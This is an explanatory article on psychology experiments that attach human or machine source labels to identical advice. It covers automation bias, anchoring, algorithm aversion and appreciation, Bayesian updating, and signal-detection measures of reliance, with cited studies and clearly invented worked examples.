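# Experiments that give the same advice under a human or a machine label

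## Why experiments give the same advice under different source labels

Source-label experiments come from psychology and from human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. The researcher gives every participant the same advice and varies only the source label, which states who or what produced it. The label may name a computer program, an expert, a fellow student or a crowd. The label effect is the difference in how people respond to the same advice under two labels. Researchers measure it to find out whether people follow automated aids because the advice comes from a machine, or for reasons that would apply to advice from anyone.

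A single trial shows why experiments need to test whether the source label matters. A student sees a photograph of terrain for about three quarters of a second and has to decide whether it contains a camouflaged soldier. There is no soldier, but a computer routine that scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a human being displays the word "present" and a red circle. The student can take as long as she likes to answer, and she says the soldier is there.

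*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a task in which participants viewed about 200 slides. They knew that a routine was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group.

The student gave a wrong answer because she followed wrong advice, which is a commission error. An omission error is a failure to act because the aid gave no alert, so it requires an aid that gives alerts only when it detects something. A pilot who relies on a warning light makes an omission error by overlooking a falling gauge while the light is off.

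Both kinds of error are usually counted as automation bias, which means using an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which calls the cue a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition includes the cause of the error, but the trial records only the student's answer, which doesn't show whether she replaced her own judgment with the cue or weighed the two and got it wrong.

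Misuse is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, and disuse is relying on it less. A commission error alone doesn't show misuse, because reliance becomes misuse only when the person would have done better by ignoring the aid. If the student alone would be right on 70% of slides and the routine is right on 90%, she does better by always agreeing with it than by always using her own judgment, even though 10% of her answers will then be commission errors.

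### Three reasons for agreeing with a wrong aid

The student may have agreed with the advice because it came from a machine. Mosier and Skitka proposed this explanation in 1996 as the authority hypothesis. Dzindolet and colleagues included it in their framework, in which people see the computer as the expert, believe it is more reliable, and so trust it more. If this is the only reason she agreed, the same red circle would have influenced her less if she had thought another student put it there.

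Or the student may have agreed simply because she was given a suggestion. Anchoring is the pull of a suggested answer on a judgment, whoever suggested it. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman described how people who start from different values arrive at different estimates, each biased toward its starting value. *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports this pull even when participants had been told the advice was useless, so respect for the adviser is unlikely to explain it. Anchoring is not always a mistake. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, prefers to call it a heuristic that can backfire, and gives the example of a buyer who values a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adjusting for the extra room. The adjustment is harder to see in a yes-or-no task. Presumably the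 word "present" gives the student a hypothesis, and she then counts a doubtful patch of shadow in its favour.

The last candidate is effort. Psychologists describe people as cognitive misers, who think no harder about a problem than they must. An aid that has already scanned the picture lets them skip that work. Dzindolet and colleagues write that, at the extreme, a person adopts the aid's answer at once; in milder cases, she gives it too much weight in her own reasoning. They cite an experiment in which pilots who received a poor route from an automated planner explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no route. But a colleague's answer saves the same work as a computer's. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, names a related source of over-reliance, social loafing, the habit of working less hard in a team than alone. He also applies the term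 automation bias to advice from humans, whereas the definition above covers only automated cues.

Saying "she saved effort" can also blur the difference between failing to look at other evidence and looking at it but discounting it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, asks which of these people do when they make commission errors. To find out, Skitka used written scenarios that made the automated and non-automated information equally salient. If people still side with the automation when the contrary reading is in plain view, they are not saving the effort of looking for it. The report also considers an "action bias", a preference for doing something over doing nothing, which would make people more likely to follow any advice to act, whatever its source.

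### What a comparison with unaided people leaves open

The obvious way to test an automated aid is to give it to one group and withhold it from another. Skitka did this with 80 students who flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18.

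This is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful, but no evidence that a machine was needed for this effect. A human co-pilot who called out 94 events in 100 might have had the same effect on the students, but no group in the experiment had such a co-pilot.

Skitka could not compare commission errors between students with and without the aid. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Unaided students received no recommendations, so there was no equivalent figure for them. The soldier task allows this comparison because an unaided student can also answer "present" to an empty slide. Without the unaided error rate on the same slides as a baseline, we can't know how many of the aided students would have gone wrong anyway.

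Comparing people who have an aid with a baseline group who don't cannot show why the aid leads to errors. The group with the aid sees a suggested answer, has an excuse not to check, and believes the advice comes from a machine. Each of these differences would raise the number of wrong answers when the aid is wrong. Anchoring, effort-saving and authority therefore all predict the same result, so even a large effect in a large sample cannot favor one explanation over the others.

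Recent medical work also lacks a comparison between human and AI labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience much less accurate. Every suggestion carried the AI label, so the experiment cannot show whether a senior colleague's wrong opinion would have reduced their accuracy less.

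Without a comparison to human advice, a study can also make people seem to distrust machines. In some of the soldier studies that Dzindolet and colleagues summarise, students saw the routine's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether a small reward should depend on their own decisions or on the routine's, and 81% of those who had learned that the routine was far more accurate still chose their own. Bogert points out that most people are overconfident and give too little weight to anyone's advice. These students may well have chosen their own decisions over a more accurate student's too. Bogert criticises much of the well-known research on algorithms for this reason, because it measures how far people move from their own opinion toward an algorithm but not how far they would have moved toward a person.

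Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between their studies to the order of events. Students erred more often by following the routine's answer than by ignoring it when they saw it first, but neglected it when it came after their own. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by automation bias, which they think can operate only if the routine's answer arrives before the person has decided. They call the evidence indirect because it compares separate studies. Anchoring explains the results equally well. People who see an answer first anchor on it, whoever gives it, while people who have already decided anchor on their own answer and give later advice too little weight. Choosing between the two explanations would require testing the same sequence with a human adviser.

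### Four groups and what their differences measure

Researchers can fix this by adding that human adviser and keeping everything else the same. In an example with invented numbers, they randomly assign participants to four groups and show them all the same slides without a soldier. The first group gets no advice. The others see the same wrong word, "present", at the same moment and in the same typeface. The second group reads nothing about the word's source, the third reads that a trained human observer gave it, and the fourth reads that a computer program did. Participants answer wrongly 20% of the time with no advice, 35% with unattributed advice, 40% with the human label and 48% with the machine label.

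| Comparison (invented figures) | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unattributed advice minus no advice | 15 points | The effect of having any suggestion: anchoring, saved effort, and whatever people assume about an unnamed source |
| Human label minus unattributed advice | 5 points | What naming a human adds |
| Machine label minus unattributed advice | 13 points | What naming a machine adds |
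| Machine label minus no advice | 28 points | Everything at once; the only figure a two-group study could report |
| Machine label minus human label | 8 points | The label effect |

Of the 28 points between the first and last groups, 20 also appear when the adviser is human, and only 8 depend on the adviser being a machine. A study with only those two groups might have called all 28 points automation bias.

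Both groups see the same suggestion, so both are subject to the influence that a suggestion has regardless of its source. Participants in both groups can also avoid further thought by agreeing. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes these shared influences. The remaining difference is the effect of labelling the adviser a "computer" rather than a "human observer", provided that the labels tell participants nothing else, such as how accurate the adviser is.

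Comparing the two labels cancels out effort-saving only to the extent that it is equal under both. If people think less about the picture when the advice is labelled as a program's than when it is labelled as a human's, some of the 8-point difference will come from that reduced thinking. That part still belongs in the label effect, because the machine label caused it. The difference therefore measures how much more people follow advice with the machine label, whatever the reason. To find out why, a researcher has to measure something else, such as how long people looked at the picture or what they checked.

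The unattributed group is less informative than it seems, because people who read an anonymous "present" on a computer screen will guess at a source, and many will guess the computer. The 5-point and 13-point differences, which involve this group, are therefore less reliable than the 8-point difference between the two groups that were told a source. Some experiments omit the unattributed group for this reason or to save participants, which loses little information if the aim is only to measure the label effect.

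If the machine group's result had been 40% instead of 48%, the label effect would have been zero, but a study with no human label would still have reported 20 points of harm from the aid. Something close to this happened in an experiment with physicians that Sánchez cites. The same incorrect advice impaired diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether the physicians thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez concludes that over-reliance of this kind "is not specific to machines".

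The design also needs trials with correct advice. A person who leans toward the machine makes more errors when it is wrong and fewer when it is right, so trials with only wrong advice would make any trust in a machine look like a defect. In Skitka's flight experiment, the students with the aid did better overall despite the events they missed, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the students without it.

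### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The label effect is called algorithm aversion when people give a machine's advice less weight than equally good human advice, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. The invented example shows appreciation, but the term doesn't imply that the extra weight is beneficial. In that example, it added 8 points of error.

Bogert takes a different definition from a 2020 review, which describes aversion as reluctance to use algorithms that are superior but imperfect. By that definition, a person who ignores all advice is averse to algorithms. An experiment that compares labels would show no aversion in that person, because they would ignore the advice under either label. Some of the disagreement over whether people like or dislike algorithms probably comes from using these two definitions.

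A participant can also show both algorithm appreciation and disuse. Suppose she is right 70% of the time alone and has two advisers, a program and a person, each right 90% of the time. When she disagrees with an adviser, she follows the program 60% of the time and the person 40% of the time. She shows appreciation because she follows the program more often than the person, and disuse because she still relies on the program less than its accuracy warrants.

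### Two lines of research

The design has two origins, one of which is human factors researchers' study of accidents. Dzindolet and colleagues open their report with the American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew had picked the first navigational beacon on the flight computer's list, which was the one for Bogotá, behind them. It is unclear whether the computer's involvement mattered, since people may also pick the first item on a printed list.

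Skitka and Mosier, working with NASA, studied such errors as a product of automation. Dzindolet's group went further and treated the operator and the computer as a team with one non-human member. Psychologists already knew that human teams can lose performance through faulty thinking, misplaced trust and diffusion of responsibility, among other things, and the group applied these ideas to teams that include a computer. This made a human team-mate the natural comparison for the computer. In 2002 Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments with nearly 275 students on a visual detection task, partly to compare reliance on automated aids with reliance on humans.

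Research on advice-taking began with human advisers and added machines later. Its standard tool is the judge-advisor design, which Schultze et al. (2015) trace to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A person answers a question, receives advice, and may then revise the answer. The size of the revision shows how much the advice counted. Researchers repeatedly found that people revised too little, and they had developed several explanations before algorithms became a common topic in the field. Bogert's experiments belong to this tradition. They present identical advice as coming from an algorithm or a human crowd, and describe the algorithm the same way throughout. Bogert chose a crowd because the internet has made crowd opinion, in the form of ratings and reviews, as easy to consult as a program.

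Human factors and judge-advisor researchers use this design differently. In human factors tasks, the aid usually answers before the operator does, and researchers count errors. In judge-advisor studies, people give their own answer first, and researchers measure how far they then move toward the advice. Anchoring therefore pulls people toward the advice in human factors tasks and away from it in judge-advisor studies. If researchers in one tradition find over-reliance and those in the other find under-reliance, their results don't necessarily conflict about how people treat machines.

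## What a source label tells people besides who gave the advice

The invented figures above gave a label effect of 8 points, assuming that participants learn nothing from the labels except who gave the advice. This is hard to ensure. A student who reads that a computer program found a soldier in the picture knows almost nothing about this program, so she relies on what she believes about programs in general. If she reads that a trained observer found the soldier, she relies on her beliefs about trained observers instead.

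A participant who reads a source label forms an expectation of how often the adviser is right. She may also attribute a pedigree to the adviser, meaning a level of expertise, such as expert or novice, that is separate from whether it is human or machine. The label "trained observer" indicates a pedigree, but she has to guess one for "computer program."

People may also expect a machine to make different kinds of error than a human would. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* describes experts who judged investments with advice from an AI. They believed that correctly recommending an investment requires tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and that an AI could not use such knowledge effectively. When the AI recommended investing, its advice had no significant effect on their evaluations, but they were more willing to accept its advice not to invest. So the same label can lead people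 to give more weight to one recommendation and less to another.

People can also infer from a label whether an adviser is likely to make the same mistakes they do. A patch of shadow that fools one student will probably fool a fellow student too, whereas a program that scans for contrasts may go wrong on other slides. A second opinion is worth more when its errors differ from one's own. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice). They asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. People's first judgments agreed with the AI's in 62.5% of cases, and the correlation between the two was only 0.233, so participants who expected the AI to make different mistakes from theirs would have been right.

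Labels also prompt guesses about motives. *Fairness Vs. Sociability*, a conference poster by Choi and Chao (2021), reports that people reacted better to an AI's decision than to a human's when the outcome was bad for them, because they thought the AI was fairer. When the outcome was good, they reacted worse to the AI, which seemed less sociable. These were decisions about people rather than advice to them, so the findings are only loosely comparable. A human adviser can also be held accountable for a mistake, which may be a reason to prefer a human regardless of accuracy.

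### The machine heuristic

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called one set of these beliefs the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or consistent than people. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) summarises his account, in which features of an AI system act as cues that trigger mental shortcuts, which can be favourable or unfavourable depending on the person. In a label experiment, the label is the cue. The student reads "computer program", remembers that computers don't get tired or careless, concludes that this one is probably right, and agrees with its advice without having learned anything about the program itself.

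If the machine heuristic includes only favourable beliefs about machines, it explains algorithm appreciation but has trouble explaining algorithm aversion. If it also includes unfavourable beliefs, it fits any result, unless researchers measure people's beliefs before seeing how they respond. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure these beliefs. They collected descriptions of machines from 270 people in an open-ended survey, used the answers to write questions for another 448, and checked the scale's structure on 411 more. They also identified six sets of descriptions that make up the heuristic: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Rigid and superfluous are unfavourable. Someone who thinks machines are both expert and rigid might trust the routine on an ordinary slide but doubt it on an unusual one.

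These surveys show that people differ measurably in the belief, but they did not test responses to advice, so they cannot show that the belief causes label effects. A direct test would give people the scale first, then randomly assign labels and check whether the machine label increases the weight given to advice more among high scorers than low scorers. Some doubt would remain, because high scorers may also differ in other ways, such as experience with computers. The best available evidence on why labels have an effect comes from ratings of expertise, which apply to both human and machine advisers.

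### How far belief should move

Suppose the student thinks there is a 30% chance that a slide contains a soldier, and then hears "present". How far her belief should rise depends on how accurate she takes the source to be. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the source answers "present" when there is a soldier, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers "present" when there is none. A source that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of slide has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a ratio of 9. Her starting odds are 3 to 7, so the new odds are 27 to 7, a probability of 79%.

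Counting slides gives the same result. Among 1,000 slides that each deserve a 30% estimate, 300 contain a soldier and 700 don't.

| Accuracy she expects | "Present" when there is a soldier | "Present" when there is none | Belief after hearing "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 79% |
| 80% | 240 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 63% |
| 70% | 210 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 50% |

If a participant thinks the program is 90% accurate and the human observer is 70% accurate, the same advice of "present" should leave her 79% sure that the target is there under the machine label and 50% sure under the human label. In a yes-or-no task, she would then answer "present" after the program's advice but have no reason to prefer either answer after the observer's. When the slide is empty, she would therefore make more commission errors under the machine label, even though she reasoned correctly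 in both cases.

A label effect alone therefore does not prove bias. If both sources are really 80% accurate, she overrates the program and underrates the observer, but that is a factual mistake that information could correct. An experimenter who tells her that both are 80% accurate, on slides with and without soldiers alike, gives her a reason to reach 63% with either source. If her answers still differed by label, that would be better evidence that the word "computer" has an influence of its own.

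The words "on slides with and without soldiers alike" matter because sources with the same overall accuracy can deserve different weight. Suppose one adviser correctly identifies 290 of the 300 slides with soldiers and 510 of the 700 empty slides, while another correctly identifies 170 with soldiers and 630 empty ones. Both are right 800 times in 1,000. But if the first adviser says "present", the student should put the chance of a soldier at 60%, and if the second says it, at 71%. If she assumes that programs say "present" too often and people too rarely, she will still have reason to weigh their advice differently after being told that both are "80% accurate".

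The same goes for independence. An adviser who is right 80% of the time in general may be right only 60% of the time on slides like the one in front of her, because the same shadow misleads them both. His answer of "present" should then raise her estimate from 30% to 39%, not to the 63% that 80% accuracy would justify.

People do not update like this. Kovach and colleagues found that participants left their estimates unchanged 78.6% of the time. On average, participants moved little when the recommendation confirmed a confident opinion and a good deal when it contradicted one. A simple rule fitted the data much better than the researchers' modified Bayesian model: people already on the recommended side of 50% stay put, and the others move 56% of the way to 50%. Someone at 30% would end at about 41%. A more flexible version of the rule, which fitted slightly better, would take that person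 to about 46%. Bayes' rule would take them to 58%, given the AI's 76% accuracy and assuming it was equally accurate for both age groups. Finding no label effect therefore doesn't prove good judgment either, since people could use advice from both sources equally poorly.

### The human on the other side of the comparison

If perceived competence matters this much, changing how the advisers are described should reverse a label effect. Hou and Jung (2021) did this in *Who is the Expert?*. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, answered questions such as how long a red line was or how many people in 100 would find one of two paintings more creative. They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Hou and Jung measured the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved from the first answer toward the advice, as a share of the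 distance between the two.

In one experiment, Hou and Jung labeled the advisers an "Artificial Intelligence System" and "another Mturker", a worker like the participants. Participants read that each adviser had scored higher than most people in an earlier experiment. The weight of advice was 0.57 for the AI and 0.45 for the worker, a clear case of algorithm appreciation. Hou and Jung then repeated the experiment with a group of experienced experts as the human adviser and an algorithm made by combining several workers' answers as the machine adviser. This time the weight was 0.58 for the experts and 0.45 for the algorithm.

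After each set of questions, participants rated the adviser's "expert power", the influence it had because it seemed knowledgeable. These ratings reversed along with the weight of advice, and once Hou and Jung accounted for them, the label effect was close to zero in both experiments. This fits the idea that labels work through perceived competence, but the evidence is weaker because participants gave the ratings after deciding how far to follow the advice. Some may have called an adviser knowledgeable because they had just agreed with it.

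A larger experiment put six labels side by side. Each participant met one human and one machine.

| Label | Description | Weight of advice | Expert power (3 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A group with years of experience | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| AI | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.61 | 16.5 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| Algorithm | Combines several workers' answers | 0.51 | 15.5 |
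| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 | 12.6 |
| Mturker | Scored higher than most earlier participants | 0.41 | 14.0 |

In Hou and Jung's results, the values for the three machine labels range from 0.51 to 0.61, and those for the human labels range from 0.41 to 0.69. Comparing only the AI with the worker would have suggested appreciation, comparing only the algorithm with the experts would have suggested aversion, and comparing only the computer with the random person would have been inconclusive. After Hou and Jung corrected for the number of comparisons, the only significant differences were between the experts and the two ordinary humans. Much of what looks like an attitude to machines may therefore be a difference between human advisers.

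These experiments excluded most of their participants, which is a serious weakness. Only 47 of 120 remained in the first, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the last. Hou and Jung set the exclusion rules in advance, but one rule removed anyone whose revisions fell far outside the range between their first answer and the advice, so it selected people by the outcome being measured. The exact weights therefore deserve little confidence. The reversal is more convincing because both experiments used the same procedure.

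Hou and Jung's survey of earlier studies found a similar pattern. Aversion tended to appear where the human was a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", and appreciation where the human was another participant. The studies also differed in their tasks, and many of the aversion results concern medicine or moral decisions, so the pattern alone could not show that the human's expertise made the difference. Bigman and Gray's experiments mostly found aversion, but appreciation appeared when they gave the doctor a 75% success rate and the computer system 95%.

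Some pairs of labels differ in more than human versus machine, and the extra difference is easy to miss. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with the same argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a "human". An expert system is a kind of program, but its name contains the word "expert", while "human" doesn't suggest any expertise. In one of their own studies, Logg and colleagues compared a participant chosen at random from a pool of 314 with an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. An average of many estimates usually beats a single one, so a person with no opinion about algorithms would have good reason to prefer the algorithm.

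Bogert's comparison has the advantage of removing that imbalance by using a human crowd. But it leaves open how large a crowd people imagine and how much data they think an algorithm has learned from. *Whose Wisdom?* (2025) separately varies whether a system relies on machine learning or the wisdom of the crowd and whether its data are small, medium or large in scale. This lets researchers distinguish a preference for algorithms from a preference for more data.

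### What to call the machine

The machine's name also affects how people see it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the machine seemed and 18% of the variation in how capable it seemed. People thought "artificial intelligence", "computer" and "computer program" were more capable than "decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model".

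But when the same people rated the machine against humans on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term used for the machine made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people compare a machine with humans, they may take every term to mean "not a human". If so, wording should matter less when each participant sees both a human and a machine label than when each sees only one.

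In another experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work, made either by a manager or by a machine under one of six names. For evaluating an employee's performance, people trusted the machine less than the manager whatever it was called. For assigning maintenance jobs, they trusted an "AI", "algorithm", "automated system" or "sophisticated statistical model" significantly less than the manager, but not a "computer program" or "robot". Lee's original study had used "algorithm" and found no significant difference for this task, so wording alone cannot explain why the two studies' results differ. Also, finding a significant difference from the manager for one name but not for another doesn't prove that the two names affect trust differently.

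These are ratings, and people do not always act on the preferences they state. Kornowicz and Thommes told participants whether an expert, an algorithm or both had chosen the information that an advisory model used. Participants who could choose among the three liked the combination best and the algorithm alone least, but those assigned to one at random relied on the advice equally. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a name can change behaviour. The researchers assigned 568 people to different terms and measured how much weight they gave the advice. People followed an "algorithm" more than a "chatbot", both for predicting stock prices and for judging romantic attraction. A study that compares a "chatbot" with a person could therefore find less appreciation of machine advice than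 one that compares an "algorithm" with the same person.

### How researchers make the advice identical

To put two labels on the same advice, researchers usually have to deceive people about at least one of them. In Hou and Jung's experiment, both labels were false. Whatever the label, software generated the suggestion by adding or subtracting a random number between 6 and 9 from the participant's first answer, and participants learned this only at the end. This keeps every suggestion about equally far from the participant's own answer, so that no adviser seems wiser or more foolish because it disagrees more. But the accuracy of the advice then depends only on the participant's first answer and a random number, so the results can show which label people followed more, but not whether they followed it too much.

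Kovach and colleagues object that keeping the advice the same under both labels changes what the experiment is about. Human and AI judgments are only weakly related, so a human adviser whose answers match an AI's is not typical, even if the adviser is a real person whom researchers picked for that match. Such people would be hard to find, since only five of the 377 participants in the photograph task had judgments that correlated with the AI's above 0.5. Participants may also have beliefs about how humans and AIs differ, and advice that doesn't fit its label could distort how they use it.

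This matters more in longer tasks. A single answer of "present" could come from a person or a machine. Over 200 slides, though, participants may find it odd that a supposedly human observer never tires and keeps making the mistakes of a contrast detector. They may then stop believing the label or revise their idea of the observer. Either would shrink the label effect for reasons unrelated to attitudes to machines.

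The objection is strongest against practical conclusions. When a hospital replaces a colleague's second opinion with a program's, it changes both the advice and its source, and a label experiment cannot predict the combined effect. If the question is only whether people respond to the word "computer", an unusual human adviser is acceptable as long as participants find him believable. Vodrahalli and colleagues used deception to present such an adviser, and Kovach and colleagues interpret their data as showing similar revisions under human and AI labels.

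### Labels that change checking and anchoring

The effects of authority and saved effort are hard to tell apart when people check advice less under one label than under the other. In another invented case, the advice is wrong. Participants who check it against the picture spot the error 80% of the time, and those who don't check follow it. Under the human label, half the participants check and 60% answer wrongly. That includes the 50% who didn't check and 10% who checked but missed the error. Under the machine label, only 30% check and 76% answer wrongly. The 16-point difference is an effect of authority, because people checked less when they believed the advice came from a machine. It is also an effect of saved effort, because all the extra errors come from people who didn't check. If the experimenter made everyone check, 20% would answer wrongly under either label.

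The machine label can also make people examine a decision more closely. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's advice to invest prompted experts to re-examine the investment using their tacit knowledge, and they often disagreed with the advice. The same asymmetry did not appear with human advice. A researcher who recorded only the final evaluations might have concluded that the experts ignored the AI's advice, even though it had led them to take a closer look.

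Source labels probably also affect anchoring. People move away from a suggested number until they feel they have adjusted enough, and they are likely to stop sooner if they trust the source. If they trust a program more than a person, stopping sooner under the machine label adds to the label effect.

To separate these routes, researchers have to vary people's chance to check the picture as well as the label. They could show the picture so briefly that nobody can look again, or make everyone inspect it for a fixed time before answering. If the label still has an effect when everyone has the same chance to check, reduced checking cannot fully explain it. Viewing times alone are harder to interpret, since a long look may mean doubt or slow reading.

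### Design remedies

Telling participants how accurate each source is removes the most obvious difference between labels. Researchers should give hit and false-alarm rates separately, because a trigger-happy adviser and a cautious one can have the same overall accuracy. Kovach and colleagues told about half their participants the AI's overall accuracy and how often it made each recommendation for people who were actually over or under 21. These participants revised their estimates much as those without the figures did. Kovach and colleagues think this may be because people's average beliefs about the AI's accuracy were already roughly right. If so, the figures would matter more where beliefs are wrong.

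The format of performance information may also affect how people respond to advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment by You and colleagues in which algorithm appreciation declined when participants saw a series of performance figures instead of an average. The experimenters attributed the decline to the extra mental work of reading the series. Identical wording can also differ in meaning, as it did for the AI and the worker who had both "scored higher than most".

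It is therefore worth asking participants for numerical estimates of each source's hits and false alarms. A researcher can then work out how far each person's beliefs would justify moving toward the advice, and compare that with how far the person moved. In the photograph task, people who thought the AI 10 percentage points more accurate gave its recommendation about 0.034 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, while people more confident in their own judgment gave it less. A logic-task study by He and colleagues likewise found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI. Researchers therefore need to ask about self-confidence as well as the adviser. Asking before the advice avoids the problem with Hou and Jung's ratings, but draws attention to accuracy. Having a separate group rate the labels without doing the task avoids both problems, but gives only averages.

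Manipulation checks show whether participants took in the label. Langer and colleagues asked people at the end which term they had read, and excluded 6 of 417 in one study and 24 of 722 in the other for answering wrongly. People can remember the words "trained observer" without believing that one exists, so experiments that use deception also need to ask whether participants believed the label. If one label is less believable than the other, excluding the people who fail may leave groups that are no longer comparable. Reporting the results with and without those people shows how much the exclusions matter.

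People guess at the source of unlabelled advice, so researchers who include an unlabelled arm should ask participants at the end who or what they thought gave the advice, and how accurate they thought that source was. Using several human labels and several machine labels, as Hou and Jung did in their six-label experiment, makes researchers less likely to mistake a reaction to one unimpressive human or one impressively named program for a general attitude to machines.

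## How reliance on advice is measured

A label effect is the difference between people's measured reliance on advice labeled as human and on the same advice labeled as machine, and every common measure of reliance is incomplete. Yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a camouflaged soldier is present, need different measures from tasks with numerical answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The percentage of correct answers does not show whether someone sees poorly or is quick to say "present". Suppose Anna and Ben each look at 100 slides with a soldier and 100 without. Anna says "present" on 90 of the slides with a soldier and 40 of the empty ones, and Ben says it on 60 and 10. Both are right 150 times out of 200, but Anna gives four times as many false alarms as Ben.

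Signal detection theory assumes that each slide gives the viewer some amount of evidence that a soldier is present. Slides with a soldier give more on average, but the amounts overlap, because some soldiers are well hidden and some shadows look like men. The viewer says "present" when the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the average evidence from the two kinds of slide, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages.

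d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Anna and Ben both have a d′ of 1.53, so they are equally good at telling soldiers from shadows. Anna leans toward answering "present", with a c of −0.51, while Ben leans toward "absent", with a c of +0.51.

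These formulas assume that the evidence from both kinds of slide follows normal curves of equal spread. They also fail when someone gives no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers often add half a response to each count. In addition, c measures how far someone leans toward one answer, but not why. Anna may lean toward "present" because she expects soldiers on most slides, because she thinks missing a soldier is worse than a false alarm, or because she is following a program whose advice is often "present".

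### The contingent criterion model

In 1985, Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of how a person can combine her own view with an aid's yes-or-no answer. The aid answers first. The person then examines the picture with the same sensitivity as she would alone, but she uses a lower criterion for answering "signal" if the aid said "signal" and a higher one if it said "no signal". She overrules the aid only when her own evidence against it is strong enough.

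Bayes' rule gives the ideal size of this shift. If errors cost the same on both kinds of slide, the ideal cut-off is at the point where the likelihood ratio β, the probability of that evidence with a signal divided by its probability without one, is

β = (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the chance of a signal given the aid's answer. *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of how efficiently people use diagnostic aids, turns this into a criterion:

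c = ln β ÷ d′

In a hypothetical task, half the slides contain a soldier. A student whose unaided d′ is 1.5 has an aid that is right 90% of the time, whether or not a soldier is present. Without the aid, and with a neutral criterion of 0, she is right on about 77% of slides and gives a false alarm on 23% of the empty ones. When the aid indicates "signal", the chance of a soldier is 90%, so β is 1/9 and her best criterion is ln(1/9) ÷ 1.5, or about −1.46. When the aid indicates "no signal", her best criterion is about +1.46.

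On an empty slide, an ideal user's evidence is centred 0.75 standard deviations below the midpoint. After a false alarm from the aid, her cut-off is 1.46 standard deviations below the midpoint, or 0.71 below the centre of her evidence. In a normal distribution, 76% of the evidence lies above that cut-off, so she repeats about 76% of the aid's false alarms. Alone, she would have been wrong on only 23% of the same slides.

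She still does much better with the aid. In 1,000 slides, the aid gives 50 false alarms and misses 50 soldiers. She repeats 38 errors of each kind and corrects the other 12, and she wrongly overrules the aid on about 12 of the 900 slides it got right. She therefore makes 88 errors, compared with 100 for the aid alone and 227 for the student alone, so her accuracy rises from about 77% to 91%. A researcher who looked only at the slides where the aid gave a false alarm would see her error rate rise from 23% to 76%, and might report severe automation bias even though she could not have used the aid better.

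| How the student uses the aid | Criterion after "signal" | Aid's false alarms repeated | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 23% | 77% |
| Shifts half as far as ideal | −0.73 | 49% | 89% |
| Shifts by the ideal amount | −1.46 | 76% | 91% |
| Shifts twice as far as ideal | −2.93 | 99% | 90% |
| Always agrees | No cut-off | 100% | 90% |

The ideal rate of commission errors depends on the aid's accuracy, the person's own d′ and how serious each kind of error is. The same student should repeat 32% of the false alarms from an aid that is right only 60% of the time. Repeating half would be relying too much on that aid but too little on the 90% one. If her own d′ were 1.0 instead of 1.5, she should repeat 96% of the 90% aid's false alarms. If her d′ stayed at 1.5 but missing a soldier were three times as bad as a false alarm, β would fall to 1/27 and she should repeat 93%. Commission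 errors show bias only when people make more of them than the best use of the same aid would produce.

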